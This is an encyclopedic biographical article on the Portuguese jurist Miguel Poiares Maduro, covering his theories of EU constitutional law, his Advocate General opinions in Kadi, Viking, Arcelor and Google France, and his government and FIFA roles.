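# Miguel Poiares Maduro: from European constitutional law to digital governance

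## Education, early academic career and theory of European law

Miguel Poiares Maduro, born in Coimbra in 1967, is a Portuguese jurist who made his name as a theorist of the constitutional law of the European Union. He later advised the EU's highest court, sat in the Portuguese government, chaired a committee at FIFA, the governing body of world football, and came to lead the board of a European network that works on online disinformation. His *Curriculum Vitae* and the European University Institute's profile, *Luis Poiares Pessoa Maduro*, give these main posts:

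- 1997–1999: professor, Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa
- from 1999: professor, Universidade Nova de Lisboa (later on leave)
- 2003–2009: Advocate General, Court of Justice
- 2009–2013: professor, European University Institute (EUI), Florence, and founding director of its Global Governance Programme
- 2013–2015: Minister Deputy to the Prime Minister and Minister for Regional Development, Portugal
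- 2016–2017: chair, FIFA Governance and Review Committee
- 2017–2020: director, EUI School of Transnational Governance
- from 2020: Vieira de Almeida chair, Universidade Católica Portuguesa, and part-time professor at the EUI
- chair of the executive board, European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network set up in 2020

The Court of Justice sits in Luxembourg, with one judge from each member state. Many of its cases start in national courts, where a judge who is unsure what a rule of EU law means can pause the case and refer the question to the Court, whose answer is binding. In cases that raise a new point of law, an Advocate General first publishes an opinion on how the judges should decide. The Advocate General has no vote, and the judges need not follow the opinion or even mention it. The Court's judgments are terse, while an Advocate General can argue at length and in a personal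 voice.

Maduro took his law degree at the University of Lisbon in 1990 and worked for a year as a trainee lawyer before moving to the EUI, a postgraduate university. In 1992 he was an exchange student at the University of Wisconsin Law School in Madison, where Neil Komesar taught. Komesar's way of comparing institutions has shaped Maduro's work ever since. Maduro defended his doctoral thesis, *We the Court*, on 12 September 1996 under the supervision of Francis Snyder. It won the institute's prize for the best thesis and came out as a book in 1998. While teaching at Autónoma, he directed its Centre for European Studies. In 1998 he went to Harvard Law School on a Fulbright scholarship.

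### We the Court

The book is about Article 34 of the EU treaties (Article 30 when Maduro wrote), which forbids member states to limit the quantity of goods imported from one another or to adopt "measures having equivalent effect". Such measures are harder to recognise than quotas, and in *Dassonville* (1974) the Court of Justice defined them broadly, as any trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly or potentially. That opened ordinary national laws on labels, ingredients and advertising to review by the Court, including laws written without imports in mind.

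The leading case concerned a blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon. French producers made it with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required at least 25 per cent in such fruit liqueurs, whoever made them, so the German importer Rewe could not sell it. The German government argued that weak spirits get people used to drinking, and that producers who use less alcohol, the expensive and heavily taxed ingredient, gain an unfair advantage. In 1979 the Court rejected both arguments because Germans could already buy plenty of weak drinks and a label could tell buyers the strength. It held that goods lawfully made and sold in one member state should be free to enter the others, unless the importing state can show a pressing reason to keep them out.

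Many lawyers saw this as deregulation, because a national rule had fallen and nothing had replaced it. It invited comparison with the United States Supreme Court of the early twentieth century, which struck down state labour laws in the name of economic liberty. Maduro thought the comparison wrong. He agreed that the European Court of Justice's rulings deregulated from the point of view of the state that lost. For the Union as a whole, however, he thought the Court was harmonising. Because the EU's legislature had failed to produce common rules, the Court measured each national rule against what most member states did and removed the outliers. He called this majoritarian activism. Activist judges are usually accused of shielding a minority from an elected majority, but he argued that these judges were imposing the policy of a European majority on a single dissenting state. On this reasoning,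 a German minimum of 25 per cent would fall because other countries did not share it, but should have survived if most member states had the same rule.

Scholars of the internal market have long discussed the claim, and Schütze (2018) examined it twenty years later in *Judicial Majoritarianism Revisited*. He reviewed all the Court's Article 34 cases and found that the judges hardly ever count how many states take each position. In a rare exception from 2014, they noted that 22 member states allowed or tolerated the registration of cars with the steering wheel on the other side, which Poland refused. Among the cases Maduro's book relies on, the one that best fits the claim is *GB-INNO*, where the Commission told the Court that only Luxembourg and Germany prohibited shops from advertising a reduced price next to the old one. In most cases the Court compared only the two countries involved.

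The book also never defines what counts as a majority. Schütze points out that the fifteen smallest of the then 28 member states held about 12 per cent of the Union's population, while the four largest held more than half. In his liqueur example, Germany fixes alcohol content at 20 to 25 per cent, France fixes it at 15 to 20, and Italy does not regulate it. Depending on how one describes the rules, France is in the majority that regulates strength, in the majority that accepts drinks below 20 per cent, or in a minority of one. Majoritarian activism is a suggestive account of what the judges were doing in some cases, but it is unproven for the rest.

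Maduro did not offer it as an ideal. The book sets out three models of the economic constitution, meaning the treaty rules on the market read as limits on what public authorities may regulate. In the centralised model, EU legislation replaces national rules. In the competitive model, states must admit each other's goods, and consumers and firms choose between national rules by choosing between products. The decentralised model leaves regulation with the states and uses EU law only to stop protectionism. Each model relies on a different institution, and Maduro draws on Komesar's work to compare those institutions.

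Comparative institutional analysis starts from the point that agreeing on a goal settles little, because some institution has to pursue it, and courts, markets and legislatures all do so imperfectly. In *In Search of a Meaning and Not in Search of the Meaning*, a 2013 tribute to Komesar, Maduro wrote that this point was obvious only once somebody had articulated it. An argument for judicial intervention must therefore show both that a parliament has failed and that judges, with the information and time they have, would do better. Maduro criticised majoritarian activism for neglecting this comparison, because it attended to the failings of national lawmaking and ignored those of courts, markets and the EU's own political process.

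His alternative was for the Court to intervene only where a national political process had probably ignored outsiders, rather than second-guess national choices in general. The idea that judges should repair failures of political representation goes back to the American scholar John Hart Ely; according to Schütze, Maduro absorbed it through Komesar. Judges cannot investigate how every law came about, so Maduro proposed a rough test for suspicious laws, based on whose interests they affect. If the same interests are at stake in the same way in every member state, domestic groups in effect represent foreigners who share their interests. A ban on selling at a loss, the subject of the *Keck* judgment of 1993, hurts domestic discounters as much as foreign ones, and the domestic discounters will lobby against it. Such a law should escape review unless it discriminates. Where interests differ from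 country to country, nobody speaks for the outsiders, and the state must justify its rule.

In Cassis de Dijon, the test's result depends on whose interests the German rule is taken to affect. If the rule is a matter between distillers, it is suspect and Germany has to defend it, because French distillers had no vote in German elections and German distillers who already made liqueur at 25 per cent had no reason to argue for a weaker one. If the rule is a measure to protect drinkers' health, an interest that every country shares, it passes the test. Schütze asks whether alcohol content is a national or a cross-national interest and finds no answer in the book. Judges would have to decide what a law is for before they could apply the test.

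He also makes a more basic objection, taken from American writers on federalism. A parliament that leaves out women or racial minorities is defective, but all national parliaments leave out foreigners, and if that counts as a malfunction, every national law is suspect. The best reply comes from Maduro's later work, where he argues that states which join the Union agree to open their democracies to one another's citizens. That makes neglecting outsiders a breach of a promise, though it is a large promise to read into a trade treaty, and the people who ratified the treaty might not recognise it. Unlike free-market readers of the same article, Maduro concludes that free movement is a political right to have one's interests considered and gives nobody a general right to trade without regulation.

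### Contrapunctual law

Since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that EU law takes precedence over all national law, including constitutions, but it needs national courts to accept this. Most national constitutional courts have done so only on conditions. In its 1993 Maastricht judgment, the German Constitutional Court reserved the power to check whether EU bodies were staying within the competences Germany had given them. Each court is right by its own rules, and no higher court can decide between them. EU law therefore has what Maduro called, in his 2007 article *Interpreting European Law*, a "contested or negotiated normative authority".

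In practice the courts mostly avoided open conflict. In 1974 the German court announced that it would test EU acts against German fundamental rights for as long as the Community lacked adequate protection of its own. The Court of Justice was already building such protection from the member states' shared constitutional traditions. In 1986 the German court stopped testing EU acts, although neither court gave up its claim to final authority.

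In "Contrapunctual Law", a chapter published in 2003, Maduro turned this sort of practice into a theory. The name comes from counterpoint in music, where the rules of composition keep two or more complete melodies in harmony without reducing one to an accompaniment. Maduro proposed four principles to play the same role for courts. Pluralism allows a court to defend the identity of its own legal order, but not by denying the other orders theirs. Consistency and coherence require a national court applying EU law to fit its decision to the case law of both the Court of Justice and courts in other member states. Universalisability requires a national court that departs from the common line to give reasons any other national court could use in a similar case, which rules out an exception built for one country alone. Institutional choice applies Komesar's lesson that a court should ask, before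 deciding, whether it is the right body to decide, given the alternatives at national and European level.

Nobody enforces the principles, which Maduro describes in *Three Claims of Constitutional Pluralism* (2012) as rules that players make by playing. A court proposes a rule by deciding a case in a certain way, and it becomes a rule if others take it up. One of his examples is a 2005 ruling in which the Polish Constitutional Court found that the European arrest warrant, which required Poland to hand over its own citizens, conflicted with the constitution. The court still kept the warrant in force and gave politicians time to amend the constitution.

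The 2012 essay also defends this arrangement through the three claims in its title, each more ambitious than the last. The empirical claim is that the question of final authority in Europe is in fact open. The normative claim is that it should stay open, because each level corrects failings in the other. National democracies overlook the outsiders they affect, cannot control cross-border processes on their own, and are sometimes captured by domestic interests; EU law can help with all three. National constitutions guard against abuse of power by the Union. The third claim is that the two levels in tension come closer to the ideals of constitutionalism than either could alone, since constitutions have always divided power and left the question of "who decides who decides" partly unsettled. The argument about outsiders is that of *We the Court*, here used to justify the whole European legal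 order.

### The critics

Those who hold that EU law must simply prevail argue from equality. Each state accepted its obligations in exchange for the same obligations on the others. If any country's highest court may excuse that country from them, the bargain breaks down, and large states will find it easiest to excuse themselves. Baquero Cruz (2007) warned that the radical versions of legal pluralism could damage the rule of law. He debated this with Maduro, Mattias Kumm and Neil Walker in Florence in January 2008, and *Four Visions of Constitutional Pluralism* (2008) contains a transcript of the three-hour exchange.

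Critics on the other side argue that national constitutions already have the last word and that pluralists merely decline to admit it. Martin Loughlin has called constitutional pluralism an oxymoron because a constitution exists to establish an ultimate authority. Alexander Somek makes a more legal argument, which Maduro treats as the most developed version. Somek argues that if a national judge disobeys EU law, the judgment still stands. The state may have to pay damages, but the Union has no force to compel it. He concludes that the system in effect lets states disobey EU law in return for paying damages.

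Maduro answers that wrong judgments become final in every legal system, and that states also pay damages for breaking their own constitutions, yet nobody thinks this permits them to do so. The Union can even fine a member state that disobeys, a power the American federal government lacks over its states. These are good answers to the point about liability. Somek also objects that pluralists give no answer when a conflict can no longer be avoided, which is exactly when lawyers need one. Maduro largely concedes this and defends it. He says that the purpose of the theory is to leave the question open, and that its techniques make the question come up less often.

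Maduro is less receptive to Pavlos Eleftheriadis, who accuses pluralism of abandoning the coherence of law and prefers to judge coherence within each legal order separately. Maduro replies that because Europe's legal orders constantly interact, coherence within only one of them is artificial, and people will come to trust it less. Eleftheriadis also suspects that principles binding every court amount to a single legal order. Maduro denies this because no institution stands above the courts to impose them. Goldoni is more sympathetic but objects that the theory gives every role to courts and should include political institutions.

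The most damaging criticism of constitutional pluralism came later and arose from political developments. In *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019), Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech argued that the governments of Hungary and Poland, having packed or weakened their own courts, were using the theory to make ignoring EU law look respectable. Because pluralism allows national courts to resist EU law in some cases, it has to address what happens when a government controls the court.

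### The PSPP judgment

On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court issued a ruling that tested all these positions. The European Central Bank (ECB) had been buying government bonds since 2015 under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). An earlier dispute over a different bond programme, *Gauweiler* (2015), arose from the German court's first reference to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, as Konstadinides (2020) notes in *The German Constitutional Court's decision on PSPP*. That dispute ended peacefully. This time the Court of Justice upheld the programme, in *Weiss* (2018), and the German court refused to accept the answer. It held that the ECB had failed to show that the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aims, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by not insisting on this. The ECB had three months to supply this justification. Otherwise,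 as Just Money reported, the German central bank would have to stop buying bonds under the programme and sell those it held.

In *Some Preliminary Remarks on the PSPP Decision of the German Constitutional Court* (2020), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog the day after the judgment, Maduro called it "the wrong decision at the wrong moment". Responding was harder for him than for believers in the simple supremacy of EU law, who could say that the German court broke the law, or believers in national supremacy, who could say that it did its duty. He had spent two decades defending the right of national courts to disagree.

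He argued partly that the German court's reasoning was inconsistent. It told the ECB to pursue only monetary aims, but also to weigh them against every economic and fiscal cost, from losses on savings to property bubbles. If economic costs count, so should economic benefits, which the court had left out. He also objected that the German court treated features of the programme, such as a 33 per cent ceiling on purchases, as necessary to make it lawful, when the Court of Justice had found them sufficient. That cast doubt on the new emergency programme for the pandemic, which lacked those features.

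The rest of his argument applies contrapunctual law, though he does not use the term. He wrote that dissent is legitimate only within a shared set of principles, and that a constitutional court must remember that it belongs to a system with other legal orders whose needs differ. If the ECB answered to the German court, it would have to answer to the high courts of every member state. He compared the German court with Portugal's Constitutional Court, which had reasoned in the same inward-looking way about the country's bailout and reached the opposite conclusions about financial assistance. Two courts that each consult only their own constitution can make demands that no common policy could satisfy. The comparison illustrates universalisability well, although Maduro was not a neutral observer of the Portuguese court, having sat in the government during part of the bailout.

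Maduro also criticised the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which in his view had shown little willingness in its ruling to engage with the German court's arguments. He took the German concern about democracy seriously and looked for a way around it. If voters should not be liable for decisions made by other countries' parliaments, he argued, the Union should share risks through its own revenue, so that no state has to act as guarantor for another.

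Marc de Werd objected in a comment under the post that if lawyers criticise a court for doing what it sincerely sees as its constitutional task, because populists elsewhere may exploit the result, "then we let the abusers win", and honest judges will hesitate. His objection deserves more attention than it got. It is persuasive against the complaint about timing, but it does not affect the complaint about reasoning, which would hold even if Hungary and Poland had been models of judicial independence.

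Maduro predicted that the ECB would publish a fuller justification without admitting that it owed the German court one, that the German authorities would declare themselves satisfied, and that the Commission could avoid suing Germany. The first two predictions came true within about two months, but the Commission opened proceedings in June 2021. It dropped them that December after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law. This outcome can be seen as pluralism at work, since nobody surrendered and the bond purchases continued, but one can equally agree with Somek that politicians and central bankers found an answer at the critical moment when the theory offered none.

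His other prediction, that the judgment would encourage governments at odds with the rule of law, also looks sound. The Polish government welcomed it at once, and in October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of the ruling party's appointees, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The tribunal might well have done so without the German example. Maduro's principles distinguish the two courts, because a tribunal controlled by a government cannot claim to be correcting the Union's constitutional failings. But somebody has to decide that a court has lost its independence, which again raises the question of who decides.

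His own work of these years points to enforcement against governments that dismantle the rule of law. In 2020 he and Benedita Menezes Queiroz published a chapter whose title calls for "A Hard Law Approach" to systemic violations of Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists democracy, the rule of law and human rights among the Union's values. Hard law means binding obligations with legal consequences, unlike dialogue between courts. Constitutional pluralism, as he understands it, was never meant for governments that reject those values.

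*Constructive Versus Destructive Conflict* (2020) built on Maduro's work to defend a version of constitutional pluralism with a strong normative core. In *Is Constitutional Pluralism Illiberal?* (2021), Canihac counted both Maduro and Koen Lenaerts, the president of the Court of Justice, among those who had endorsed the doctrine. Steuer's *Pluralizmus „Európskej republiky“ a zodpovednosť ústavných súdov* reverses the usual accusation against constitutional pluralism by arguing that the autocratic tendencies visible in Central Europe in 2025 undermine it. According to Verfassungsblog's *European Society without European Private Law?* (2026), the Court of Justice recognised a European society "in which pluralism prevails" as a legal concept in *Commission v Hungary*. The phrase comes from Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, where it describes societies rather than courts, and the Court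 now determines what it requires.

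## Advocate General at the Court of Justice, 2003–2009

Maduro served as Advocate General from 7 October 2003 to 6 October 2009. His opinions in *Kadi*, on UN terrorism sanctions, and *Viking*, on the right to strike, drew attention well beyond specialists in EU law. In *Arcelor*, a national court acted largely in line with his theory of how such courts should behave. His opinion on Google's advertising business, delivered two weeks before he left, was an early attempt to decide which online services should be protected from liability for what their users publish.

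### Kadi: sanctions without a hearing

From 1999 the UN Security Council adopted resolutions requiring states to freeze the assets of people and organisations linked to the Taliban, Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. A committee of Council members drew up the list, and the EU copied it into a regulation. The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden, the following month. Neither had a hearing. Three men who had sued alongside the foundation came off the list during the litigation, although no court had looked at the evidence against them.

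The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, dismissed both challenges in 2005. It held that Security Council resolutions take precedence over EU law and that it could review them only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may depart from, such as the ban on torture.

Maduro advised the Court of Justice to reverse this, according to the Court's press release on the *Kadi* opinion (2008), issued on 16 January 2008. A week later he took the same position in *Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council & Commission* (2008). He began from the Court's old claim that the EU treaties had created a legal order of their own. If so, that order sets the conditions on which international law takes effect inside it, and the Court had already acted on this, for instance when it annulled part of the EU's approval of a trade agreement on bananas. The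 governments and EU institutions defending the freeze therefore had to find something in the treaties that exempted sanctions from review.

The United Kingdom pointed to an article protecting obligations that member states had entered into before they joined. Maduro replied that the article could not override the Union's founding principles, and that the British reading would let national authorities use the EU to escape the rights guaranteed in their own constitutions. He added that the duty to avoid conflicts also applied within the United Nations, so member states on the Security Council should try to prevent decisions that clash with those principles.

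The defenders of the freeze also argued that judges are badly placed to second-guess measures against terrorism. Maduro responded by comparing institutions, as he had in his academic work. He accepted that courts "ought not to be institutionally blind" and that the Security Council is sometimes better placed to weigh the interests involved. But he argued that fear of terrorism makes politicians likely to calm the majority at the expense of a few people with little access to politics, and that courts should then be more vigilant. He concluded that the freeze failed even a test sympathetic to its defenders, because it was indefinite and no independent tribunal could hear the other side.

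In its *Kadi* judgment of 3 September 2008, the Court of Justice agreed with him on the main point, holding that it could review the regulation fully against fundamental rights. It annulled the regulation for the two applicants but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure. Tridimas (2009) notes in *Terrorism and the ECJ* that the Court differed from him on a technical question, relying partly on a treaty article, Article 308, that he had thought unnecessary.

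The main criticism of *Kadi* is that the Court protected rights by relying on EU law rather than international law. Gráinne de Búrca argued that it had treated the UN Charter as the law of a separate legal order, and set an example that less scrupulous courts could follow. The criticism is particularly awkward for Maduro because, as Larik recalls in *The Kadi Judgment and the Treaty of Lisbon*, he invented contrapunctual law, the idea that courts should reason with other legal orders in mind. In *Kadi* he supported the EU court in treating the Security Council roughly as he would later criticise the German Constitutional Court for treating the EU.

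One reply is that the German court in 2020 refused to accept another court's ruling, whereas Kadi had no court to go to at the UN. Maduro indicated that the EU might not have had to provide its own judicial control if there had been genuine judicial control at UN level. Any court could adopt that rule, so it passes his own test of universalisability. In *Fundamental Rights in the EU*, Isiksel similarly defends the Court's decision as an act of civil disobedience against a Security Council that had misapplied the international order's own principles.

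Later events support this defence, but not completely. De Búrca had warned of a "pyrrhic victory", and Morgan answers that the ruling put pressure on the sanctions committee to reform. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. This was a real improvement, but the ombudsperson is not a court. The EU meanwhile sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He won his second case in 2013, after the UN had removed him.

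### Viking: a union as a barrier to trade

Viking Line, a Finnish company, was losing money on the *Rosella*, a ferry between Helsinki and Tallinn that competed with Estonian ships whose crews earned lower wages. In 2003 it decided to register the ship in Estonia and employ an Estonian crew. Maduro's *Viking* opinion (2007) recounts what followed. The Finnish Seamen's Union gave notice of a strike from 2 December. It demanded that Viking add eight crew members and either drop the plan or keep the crew on Finnish terms. The International Transport Workers' Federation, based in London, told its affiliated unions not to negotiate with Viking. A union that disobeyed risked expulsion, so Viking could not simply make a deal with an Estonian union.

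Viking sued in London, relying on a company's treaty right to establish itself in another member state. The free movement rules are addressed mainly to states, and the unions said the rules did not bind them.

Maduro thought free movement rules should bind private bodies when their power gives their conduct such a general effect that people cannot reasonably get around the obstacle. A shopkeeper who refuses to stock foreign goods does little harm, because the importer can go to the shop next door. But a federation that can close off every seafarers' union in Europe leaves no alternative, so the rules should apply to it. This extends the argument of *We the Court* from parliaments to private organisations, which can also shut out people who have no voice in them.

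Maduro accepted that a union bound by the free movement rules may still strike to stop a company from leaving, because he saw the common market as resting on a social contract. Workers accept the disruption that comes with open borders, and society undertakes to improve their conditions in return. His condition was that the union must not treat a move to another member state less favourably than one within the country, as ETUC's *Viking C 438/05 Summary of Advocate General Poiares Maduro* (2007) records. He would not accept a coordinated policy that split the European labour market along national lines, a reservation that the Court of Justice's press release on the *Viking* opinion (2007) put beside the headline.

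In *Viking*, decided on 11 December 2007, the Court of Justice confirmed that the rules bound the unions. It reasoned more narrowly than Maduro had, relying on the unions' role in regulating employment collectively. Wyatt (2008) reads the ruling as extending earlier case law on private bodies to strikes and boycotts. The Court was also harder on strikes than Maduro had been. It recognised a fundamental right to strike, but required the union to show that jobs or conditions were under serious threat and that milder action would not have been enough. It left the English courts to decide whether the union had met this test, but the parties settled.

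Unions and labour lawyers objected that strikes work by causing damage, so a proportionality test is hardest on the strikes most likely to succeed. This is a good objection to the judgment, but Maduro's equal-treatment condition largely avoids it. The weakness of his condition is that a court would usually have no domestic case to compare, because a company rarely cuts its wage bill to Estonian levels by moving within Finland. Once he had argued that the free movement rules applied to unions, he could not control how strictly the judges would apply them.

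### Arcelor: the theory in office

In *Arcelor* (C-127/07), steelmakers challenged a French decree on the EU's emissions trading scheme in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that the scheme breached the French constitution's principle of equality because it covered them but not competing industries such as aluminium and plastics. The decree did little more than carry out an EU directive, so a ruling on the decree would have been a ruling on the directive. The Conseil d'État found an equivalent principle in EU law and asked the Court of Justice whether the directive complied with it.

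Maduro used his opinion of May 2008 to explain why this was a sensible solution. Two courts, each bound to treat its own highest law as supreme, could avoid a conflict because the two legal orders protected the same values, and only the Court of Justice could check an EU act against them for the whole Union. This reasoning fits his theory of contrapunctual law, but a believer in the primacy of EU law could also accept it, since the French court had left the review of the directive to the Court of Justice. On the substance, he treated the scheme as a legislative experiment, which can justify unequal treatment for a limited time. The Court upheld the directive that December without taking up the constitutional discussion. His theory helped him explain a cooperative reference, but *Arcelor* did not require him to say what he would have advised if the French court had refused to make one.

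### Google France: selling other people's names

Google sold the advertisements beside its search results through AdWords. An advertiser chose keywords and supplied a short message and a link. When somebody searched for one of those keywords, the advertisement could appear under the heading "sponsored links", and Google earned money each time a user clicked on it. Any number of advertisers could choose the same keyword, and their order on the page depended partly on how much they would pay per click and how often users had clicked before. The process was automatic, and the revenue funded Google's free search engine.

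Google let advertisers choose other companies' trade marks as keywords. Louis Vuitton found that searches for its name brought up advertisements for fake bags, and that advertisers could combine the name with words such as "imitation" and "copy". A travel business and a matrimonial agency complained about advertisements for ordinary competitors. All three won in the lower French courts. France's supreme civil court, the Cour de cassation, then asked the Court of Justice whether Google had infringed the trade marks and, if not, whether it was exempt from liability as a host. The Court of Justice answered in its *Google France* judgment (2010).

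In his opinion of 22 September 2009, Maduro considered separately whether Google infringed trade marks by letting advertisers select them as keywords and by displaying the resulting advertisements. The selection was a transaction between Google and the advertiser, and the service sold was AdWords, which was not similar to trade-marked goods such as handbags. Displaying the advertisements did link the mark to competing goods, but Maduro saw no risk of confusion from the link alone, because people who search for a brand know that they will have to sift the results. They judge where a product comes from by reading the advertisement and visiting the site. He also warned that if displaying a link in response to a trade mark were an infringement, it would be hard to explain why ordinary search results were not.

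Maduro also worried that trademark owners with a veto over keywords could control information. They could block counterfeiters, but also reviewers, price-comparison sites and sellers of second-hand goods, who have good reasons to reach people searching for a brand. The owners argued that Google should be liable for helping counterfeiters. Maduro replied that printing had also multiplied opportunities for infringement, and that this was no reason to ban newspapers or their classified pages. He thought an owner should instead point to specific harm and sue under national liability rules. Google might be liable under those rules if, for example, its keyword tool suggested terms that plainly referred to fakes.

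Brand owners saw this as a licence to free-ride on their reputation, as Susan Barty, Isabel Davies and Tom Scourfield (2009) reported in *AdWords*. The judges agreed with Maduro that Google was not infringing, on the simpler ground that it did not use the marks in its own commercial communication. But they held that advertisers did use the marks, whereas Maduro had said they did not do so by selecting keywords. An owner can stop an advertisement if a reasonably attentive user cannot tell, or can tell only with difficulty, who is selling the goods.

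### The hosting exemption and neutrality

Maduro had told the trade mark owners to rely on liability law, so he had to decide whether Google could be liable at all. Under the hosting exemption in Article 14 of the EU's 2000 e-commerce directive, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if the service does not know the information is illegal and removes it quickly after finding out. Article 15 forbids states from requiring such services to monitor everything they store.

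Maduro denied AdWords the hosting exemption even though its wording seemed to fit, since advertisers supplied the text and links and Google stored them. He rejected the trade mark owners' argument that a host must do nothing but store material, because few online services could survive on that. He relied instead on what he took to be the directive's purpose, "to create a free and open public domain on the internet". He read the ban on general monitoring as expressing a principle that services seeking protection should be neutral towards the information they carry.

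In his view, the search engine met this standard because automatic algorithms ranked sites by objective criteria. Google had a financial interest in giving good results, but none in sending the user to any particular site. With AdWords, it had a direct interest in clicks on particular links because advertisers paid for them. Losing the exemption would not by itself make Google liable, which remained a question for national law.

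Lilian Edwards, then professor of internet law at Sheffield, made the most thorough objection within three months in *Stuck in 'Neutral'* (2009), an article based on research that Google UK had commissioned. She found little basis for the test in the directive, which applies to services "normally provided for remuneration" and so expects hosts to make money. The comparable American copyright statute withdraws protection from some hosts that profit directly from infringements they can control, but the European directive has no such condition. The directive already deals with hosts that are accomplices, because a host that is aware of facts making an illegality apparent loses its protection against damages.

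Edwards also attacked the contrast between advertisements and search results. Rankings are a company's opinion about relevance, and Google adjusted them constantly. It had pushed BMW far down the results for trying to manipulate them. Edwards saw no reason to consider Google partial when it sold a carmaker a high position but neutral when it demoted the same carmaker. She also asked what would happen to newspapers and small community sites that carry paid advertisements.

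The source of the funding is worth knowing, but these arguments do not depend on it. She seems right about the text of the directive. Maduro's distinction has some basis, since a company paid to place a particular message is more involved with it than one that ranks the whole web. But a company does not learn that goods are fake by being paid to link to them. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the first half of his opinion, where he warned that fear of liability would make information services block too much. Without the exemption, Google would have had that incentive for every advertisement it carried.

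On 23 March 2010 the Grand Chamber, the large formation of judges that hears important cases, kept the word "neutral" but changed its meaning. A host is neutral if its conduct is "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knows nor controls what it stores. A service does not lose the exemption by taking payment, setting the payment terms or matching a keyword to a search, but it might by helping to write the advertisement or choose the keywords. The judges left the French courts to decide whether AdWords was neutral. Stanley complained in *Off the mark* that the ruling avoided other issues, including whether Google could be liable for permitting infringement.

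The judges had also taken their definition of neutrality from a passage in the directive's preamble that, on its face, concerns services which transmit data or store it briefly on the way. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen pointed this out in the next big case, *L'Oréal v eBay*, and doubted that neutrality was the right test for hosts. He thought it would be "surreal" for eBay to lose its protection because it guided what sellers put in their listings. The Court did not follow him, and held in July 2011 that a marketplace plays an active role when it promotes sellers' offers or helps improve their presentation, and cannot rely on the exemption for those offers. This was the closest the Court came to Maduro's position, since much of what an advertising platform sells is promotion.

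The Court moved away again in *YouTube and Cyando* (June 2021), about copyrighted works that users had uploaded to YouTube and a file-hosting service. YouTube indexed the videos, offered a search function and recommended videos according to each user's profile. The Court held that these features were not enough to show that YouTube had specific knowledge of illegal content, and that using software to look for infringements did not make a platform active. Maduro's treatment of automatic ranking thus lasted longer than his treatment of advertising, although personalised recommendations are much less "objective" than the search results he had described in 2009. He returned to algorithms a decade after that, when he was working on disinformation.

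The Digital Services Act of 2022 moved the hosting exemption into a regulation with little change, and its preamble repeats the distinction between neutral processing and an active role. The Act adds that a platform does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith. It also imposes duties that apply whether or not a service is exempt. Platforms must label advertisements and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must assess the risks their systems create for public debate. These duties address part of Maduro's concern better than his own solution did, because they are suited to a platform's commercial interest in what people see and do not make it liable for every item.

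The Court found another way around the hosting exemption in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided by the Grand Chamber on 2 December 2025. Somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. Under *Google France*, the case would have depended on whether the site was active or passive. The Court instead treated the operator as a controller under data protection law, jointly responsible with the advertiser for the personal data in the advertisement. Such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person shown has explicitly consented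 or another legal exception applies. The operator cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

The Court saw no conflict with the ban on general monitoring, but a site could hardly find the sensitive advertisements without examining all of them. The Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law untouched, so the same reasoning probably applies under it. For advertisements with sensitive personal data, *Russmedia* requires more of a site than Maduro would have required of Google. He would have removed a protection and left liability to national law, whereas a site must now check such advertisements before publishing them, even if it is neutral.

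## Minister in Portugal and chair of a FIFA committee, 2013–2017

After leaving the Court, Maduro worked on the oversight of two powerful institutions. As a minister, he designed an overseer for Portugal's public broadcaster, RTP. At FIFA, he was an overseer himself until the organisation replaced him. In both posts, he held that a powerful body needs overseers it cannot appoint or remove at will.

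### In government

In 2011 Portugal agreed a €78 billion bailout with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, in return for spending cuts and reforms. Maduro joined Pedro Passos Coelho's coalition government on 13 April 2013, while it was carrying out that programme. About a week earlier, the Constitutional Court had struck down several cuts in the year's budget. Maduro belonged to the prime minister's party, the PSD, which calls itself social democratic but is centre-right. He left the government on 30 October 2015, after a general election.

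His regional development brief covered Portugal's share of the EU structural funds for 2014–2020, about €25 billion. The government reserved about €150 million of this for Portugal Inovação Social, a programme for new approaches to problems such as school failure and unemployment. Under one of its schemes, private investors paid for a project and got their money back only if the project achieved results agreed in advance. Maduro remained interested in social impact investment after leaving office, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2018 report on the subject for the European Commission's research centre.

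### The broadcaster RTP

As minister in the prime minister's office, he was also responsible for RTP, which the state owns outright. The government had planned to privatise part of it. Maduro, who had just served on an EU expert group on media freedom, chose instead to create an independent general council between the government and RTP's board. Law 39/2014, published in the official gazette, Diário da República (2014), made the council an organ of the company. Only legislation can change the rules on the council's composition and powers, and on its members' protection from removal, so a government cannot change them by voting its shares.

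The council has six members with six-year terms. The government names two and RTP's Opinion Council, an advisory body, names two more. Those four then choose the last two (Alves, 2026, *Governo indica advogada Sofia Galvão para o Conselho Geral Independente da RTP*). The media regulator, ERC, gives an opinion on nominees. In August 2014, it cleared one of the first nominees only after her reply had settled its doubts (ERC, 2014).

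The council chooses RTP's board and checks that the company meets its public service obligations. It first publishes guidelines that its choice of board must follow, according to the Conselho Geral Independente's *Linhas de Orientação Estratégica*. It does not have to hold an open competition. The government can veto only the board member in charge of finances, whom the finance ministry must approve.

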